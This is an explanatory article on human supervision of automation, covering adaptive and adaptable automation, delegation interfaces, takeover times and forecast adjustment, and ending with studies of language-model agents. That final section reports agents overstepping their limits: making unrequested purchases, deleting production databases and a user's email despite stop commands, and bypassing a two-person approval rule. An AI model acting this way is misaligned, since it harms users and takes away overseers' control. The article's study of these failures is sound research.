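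Suppose an operator supervises several drones and also checks their photographs for vehicles. When photographs pile up, software can check them for her. An adaptive system starts the software when it detects that she is falling behind, so she doesn't have to make that decision when she is busiest. But she may not notice that the software has started, or may go on relying on it after it has stopped. With an adaptable system, she starts the software herself, so she knows whether she or the software is checking the photographs, but she has to remember to start it.

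### What makes an adaptive system switch

Parasuraman, in *Adaptive Automation*, a 2007 article on supervising military robots, lists four basic triggers, which designers can also combine. The drone operator might meet them in these forms:

| Trigger | Example | What she would need to know to predict the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A new target appears | Which events count |
| Performance | She misses more than half the changes on her map | Her current score and the threshold |
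| Bodily signals | Her heart rate suggests overload | A measurement she cannot easily sense |
| Model of the operator | A model predicts that this stage of the mission will overload her | The model's prediction |

Events are the easiest trigger to predict, but they don't reflect how well the operator is coping. Performance measures do, but they may require anything from tens of seconds to many minutes of data, so help can arrive after the busy period has ended. Bodily signals respond faster, though as of 2007 nobody had reliably shown that they would work in the field.

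If the software takes over a task when an operator's score drops below 50 per cent and hands it back when the score rises above 50, an operator who hovers around that score will keep losing and regaining the task. A designer can prevent this by having the software hand the task back only above 70. But then, at a score of 60, either she or the software may have the task, depending on which threshold she crossed last. The altitude capture that pilots could not predict had the same flaw, since its behaviour depended on an earlier event that no display showed. Showing clearly who has the task would solve most of this problem.

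Even with a sign, the operator has to keep track of more than one setting. Ruff and Calhoun's *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) describes US Air Force experiments in which participants assigned new jobs to drones and then re-routed them. Participants did better when the two tasks were automated to a similar degree than when one was much more automated than the other. Ruff and Calhoun interpret this as a problem of mode awareness, in which participants acted on a wrong belief about how the automation was set. If so, an adaptive system that automates one task to relieve an overloaded operator could confuse her by leaving her tasks automated to very different degrees.

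### How much the timing matters

Adaptive automation seems to reduce workload. In a 1997 study that Parasuraman recounts, Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers an aid for planning descents. Pupil and heart rate measurements indicated less workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance.

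Parasuraman's own group tested automation that turns on when a person performs poorly. Participants supervised an aerial drone and a ground robot, answered messages, and watched a map for changes. In the adaptive condition, software took over identifying the drone's targets only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. In the static condition, it took over at a set point for everyone. Participants later noticed the most map changes with adaptive automation, fewer with static automation, and the fewest when they did everything by hand.

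The natural explanation is that the adaptive system helped the people who needed it when they needed it, but it's also possible that any change in automation makes people more alert. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this second possibility in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* by changing the degree of automation based on performance for one group and on elapsed time for the other. The groups did not perform significantly differently, though with only 24 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and the performance group also had more changes. Still, the result fits the gauge experiment, in which people monitored automation better when its reliability kept changing, so some of the benefit credited to well-timed help may come from the changes themselves.

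### Who should make the change

*Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues, 2012) compared the two approaches. Participants managed simulated drones and analysed images. In some trials they could change the degree of automation for the image task whenever they liked, and in others the system changed it according to their performance. When participants set the degree of automation themselves, they had a higher workload, but they noticed more changes in a separate detection task and felt more confident in their decisions.

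Ruff and Calhoun describe what appears to be the same experiment and add that the adaptable version improved change detection only slightly and made the image task take only slightly longer. They suggest that choosing the setting kept participants involved. This is plausible, but participants' higher confidence does not show that their decisions were better.

Participants also chose different settings, with the more extraverted tending to let the automation act unless they vetoed it and the less extraverted tending to make it wait for their consent. Adaptable automation that is predictable to the person who set it may therefore surprise whoever takes over the next shift.

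A driving experiment favoured letting the car change its own steering settings. In *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022), 24 people drove a simulated car with two settings. Turning the steering wheel 50 degrees turned the front wheels 2 degrees in the slow setting and 4 degrees in the fast one. The fast setting suited curves and the slow one suited straight roads. One version of the car switched automatically at fixed places, such as 100 metres before the curves began. In another, an arrow recommended the same switches, and the driver pressed a button to make them.

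On curves, people kept to their lane better and reported less effort when the car switched by itself, but many still ranked that version low. A driver who missed the change might steer twice as far as she intended, but the change was easy to follow because the steering changed gradually over 3.5 seconds, the dashboard changed colour, and the driver could see the curve coming. Melman and colleagues cite earlier research in which machine-initiated changes raised workload because participants found the triggers confusing or inappropriate.

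The two experiments are therefore compatible. Adaptive automation can work well when the operator can see what triggers it and the trigger is nearly always right. A curve in the road meets both conditions much better than a running average of the operator's performance on several tasks.

Having a choice does not always help, either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people who were directing uncrewed vehicles choose how much the automation told them about its advice. More transparency made people more accurate at deciding when to use the advice, but letting them choose the amount worked no better than a fixed setting.

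### Calling a play

Pressing a button to hand over a task conveys little detail. A sports coach can convey much more by naming a play, because the players have already learned it. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) applies this idea in Playbook, a *delegation interface* for uncrewed aircraft. The operator names a plan and adds as much detail as she has time for or thinks necessary.

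Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, a 2005 paper, works through a play called "Airfield Denial", in which several aircraft attack an enemy airfield:

1. The operator selects the play.
2. She marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map.
3. She can stop there and press "Finish Plan", or she can open any part of the plan and specify more. For example, she might choose the aircraft, make them fly in formation, or limit their altitude.
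4. Planning software fills in whatever she left out. If her instructions cannot work, perhaps because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports this.

A complete plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections, which would be the play and the four points.

Playbook reduces the conflict between workload and predictability because the operator and the software share a *task model*, a hierarchy of the steps that each play can contain. The operator knows without reading the plan that the aircraft will fly in, attack and fly out. She may not know their exact route, but she can specify it if it matters. She therefore spends time only on the parts of the plan that she needs to predict.

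The person can also vary how much authority she gives the automation. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes a mission to photograph a target, with a different rule for each part. The automation must get approval before launching an aircraft, can fly it to the target without consulting anyone, and may only recommend how to take the photograph. A single level of automation for the whole mission would not allow these differences.

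Users of the 2005 prototype could not define new plays, and its interface was for planning before a flight. If an operator called "Airfield Denial" with an aircraft already in the air, the software would need to leave out the take-off. Miller listed this as a problem still to solve.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested a simple version of Playbook. Participants directed a team of simulated robots that had to capture the flag of an opposing team of equal size. Participants could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

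- In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence.
- In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, with a small rise in workload.
- The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how detailed a command could be and whether it could cover several robots. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

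The third result is the most informative for a designer. A person with eight robots needs to delegate more but has less time to decide how, so extra options may not be worth the time it takes to consider them. A few good standard plays might work better. The experiments compared flexible with restricted delegation but did not test either against an adaptive system that chose for the operator.

Later Air Force work added a level of control between calling a play and flying by hand. The operator bent a line, nicknamed the "noodle", that extended from an aircraft's symbol on the map, and the aircraft followed it. According to Ruff and Calhoun, operators could typically draw a complex path in under a minute. They estimated that drawing the path took 90 per cent less of the operator's attention than flying it would have, though the estimate is based on comparing drawing times with hypothetical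 flights.

### How long it takes to step in

One of Miller's authority settings lets the automation proceed unless the supervisor overrides it. He acknowledged that nobody could guarantee she would do so in time. She has to notice a problem, understand it well enough to choose a response, and carry it out before harm occurs.

Researchers have measured these delays most thoroughly in automated driving, where a car signals its driver to take back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 75 metres. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

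The average time drivers take to resume control is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because half of all drivers may need longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car would travel about 800 metres during the slowest response.

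Drivers who take back the wheel also need time before they drive well. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. They steered more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had been looking away from the road. Drivers in the second condition, a form of adaptive automation, were by design looking away when the handover came. This may explain much of the difference, so the result may be weaker evidence than it seems that predictable handovers are safer.

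People who only supervise can lose track of the situation, so a designer should give them time to understand it again as well as to reach the controls.

### Changing an algorithm's answer

Time matters less when a person can change a machine's forecast before anyone uses it. The main risk is then that the person ignores a good forecast or makes it worse.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test. They could use their own judgement or a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could make limited changes. The size of the changes allowed hardly mattered. In a second experiment, about as many people chose the model when they could move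 each forecast by 2 points as when they could move it by 10.

People who could modify the model also forecast more accurately, but mainly because more of them used it. Dietvorst and colleagues accepted that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. A change can be harmful on average and still be worth allowing. Suppose people are off by 22 points on their own, the model is off by 17, and their adjustments raise the model's error to 18:

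| Arrangement | Average error |
|---|---|
| One-third use the fixed model, the rest use their own judgement | 20.3 |
| Three-quarters use the adjustable model, the rest use their own judgement | 19.0 |
| Everyone has to use the fixed model | 17.0 |

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts helps if they are free to refuse the model. An employer who can apply the forecasts directly would do better still, unless the staff have information the model lacks.

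People can sometimes improve a machine's forecasts by adjusting them. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies and found that staff adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of them. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy, and upward changes were less likely to help than downward ones. A large change may reflect real information, such as a planned promotion, whereas a small one is more likely to be tinkering. A company could therefore ask staff to give a reason for each change, which would discourage tinkering without taking away their control.

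### Agents directed in ordinary language

Playbook's operator and software share a fixed set of plays. An agent built on a language model has no such list, so a user can ask for almost anything, and the agent can interpret the request in ways the user did not consider. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, it successfully bought a dozen for about $31, although he had asked only for information.

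This incident is one of 695 in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a taxonomy that Wang, Zhu and colleagues published in November 2026. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, read the reports behind each candidate, and grouped the failures into 12 types. They also recorded whether the person took part in each step (453 incidents) or the agent worked on its own between points of contact (242). Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely.

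All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy. The most common, with 261 incidents, was *boundary violation*, in which an agent does more than the user thought she had delegated. Greater autonomy mostly changed the form that failures took. At low autonomy, a photo tool might alter features a student hadn't asked it to change, and she could discard the picture. At high autonomy, an agent might make a purchase or message a stranger without being asked.

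Several cases show where an attempt to step in can fail:

- **Noticing.** While Claude Cowork tidied a user's desktop, he could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.
- **Having time.** A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.
- **Being able to act.** A researcher saw an OpenClaw agent mass-deleting her email and sent repeated stop commands from her phone, which had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had deleted more than 200 messages.

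These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. The databases contain what journalists and users reported, and they are more likely to report spectacular failures. The search also missed relevant cases. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests they missed roughly 230 incidents in all. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of types may be more complete than the counts.

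In October 2026, OpenAI described agents of its own that had taken routine instructions as broader permission than the people giving them had intended.

Users also object to some actions they did request. For *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks in July 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All of them had used chatbots, but none had used such an agent. After each task, they answered seven questions on a scale of 1 to 5 and wrote about anything confusing or risky.

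| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One acknowledged telling it to send the message but still thought it should have paused for review. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*: a user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it had asked for further permission before acting. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file, although they had no complaint about the schedule itself.

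Pochampally and colleagues argue that students wanted control over the email because it was irreversible and visible to someone else. This is sensible, but the study had only one such task, and that task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. The comparison with the high-stakes submission task is also weaker than it appears, because the agent only identified a file and left the student to submit it. The study gives stronger evidence that people want different permissions for different actions than it does about which property of an action matters most.

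### What approval requests cost

The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask before acting. Fifteen of the 20 students wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. But they were thinking about one email in a 45-minute session, and the study did not test whether they would still read the prompts after a month.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon, of which 10 spend money, delete something or contact another person. If each request takes 15 seconds, approving all 200 would take the user 50 minutes, compared with 2.5 minutes for the 10. Suppose also that she catches 90 per cent of harmful actions when she gets 10 requests, but only 30 per cent when she gets 200 and starts clicking through them. If *s* is the share of harmful actions that fall among those 10, asking selectively catches more whenever

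0.9*s* > 0.3,

which means whenever *s* is more than one-third. Selective requests can catch more harm and take far less time, provided that the designer has chosen the right actions.

That condition is harder to meet than it looks. The Cursor agent that deleted the database was doing a routine task with an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete production data. A rule requiring approval for any delete operation would have caught this if software outside the agent enforced it, whereas a rule based on how risky the task sounded would have missed it. Instructing the agent isn't always enough, since Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database after he had told it not to change anything.

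Wang and colleagues point out that an existing approval step can also fail. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights and so bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes. It then took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The agent needed permissions separate from those of the person who had assigned the work.

Pochampally and colleagues propose settings such as "always ask before sending emails; never ask before searching files", which closely resemble Miller's separate authority for each subtask. They also warn that users given too many settings may allow or block everything. The robot teams of eight also suggest caution, because flexibility is only useful to someone who has time to use it. With sensible defaults, most users wouldn't have to configure anything.

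Experienced users of Claude Code tend to interrupt the agent instead of approving each step. This is a reasonable way to supervise slow, reversible work, such as editing a draft, but it would not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. Approval in advance makes most sense for fast, irreversible actions, and a visible log is often enough for the rest.

### Agents that adapt to unfamiliar partners

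Permissions and plays let people change what an agent does. Some researchers instead train agents to adjust to people they have never worked with, so that nobody has to direct the agents. In one common test, *Overcooked*, two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can.

An agent that learns by playing with copies of itself can develop habits that its copies share but people may not. For example, it might always leave onions on the left-hand counter because its copies collect them there, and then fail with a person who looks on the right. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reduced this problem by training an agent with a model of how people play. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent with many artificial partners, including earlier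 and less skilled versions of them. People scored higher with this agent than with the agents it was compared with, and they preferred it.

Neither study's main results show whether people could predict the agent, since a high score can have other causes. An agent that adapts quickly may compensate for a partner who cannot predict it. Teammates can also do well by working in parallel. *Who is Helping Whom?*, the 2025 work that measured links between teammates' actions, found that trained agents could score well in *Overcooked* while depending very little on each other.

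*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring predictability. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to interpret each other's hints. People scored about the same with a rule-based agent as with a learned agent trained to work with unfamiliar partners. They clearly preferred the rule-based agent and rated it better on most questions about trust, teamwork and how well they understood it.

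Those ratings measure how well players felt they understood their partner. To measure how well players can predict the agent, researchers could pause a game before it moves, ask the player what it will do, and compare the answer with the move. Repeating this over several games would show whether players' predictions improve as they get to know the agent or get worse as it adapts to them.
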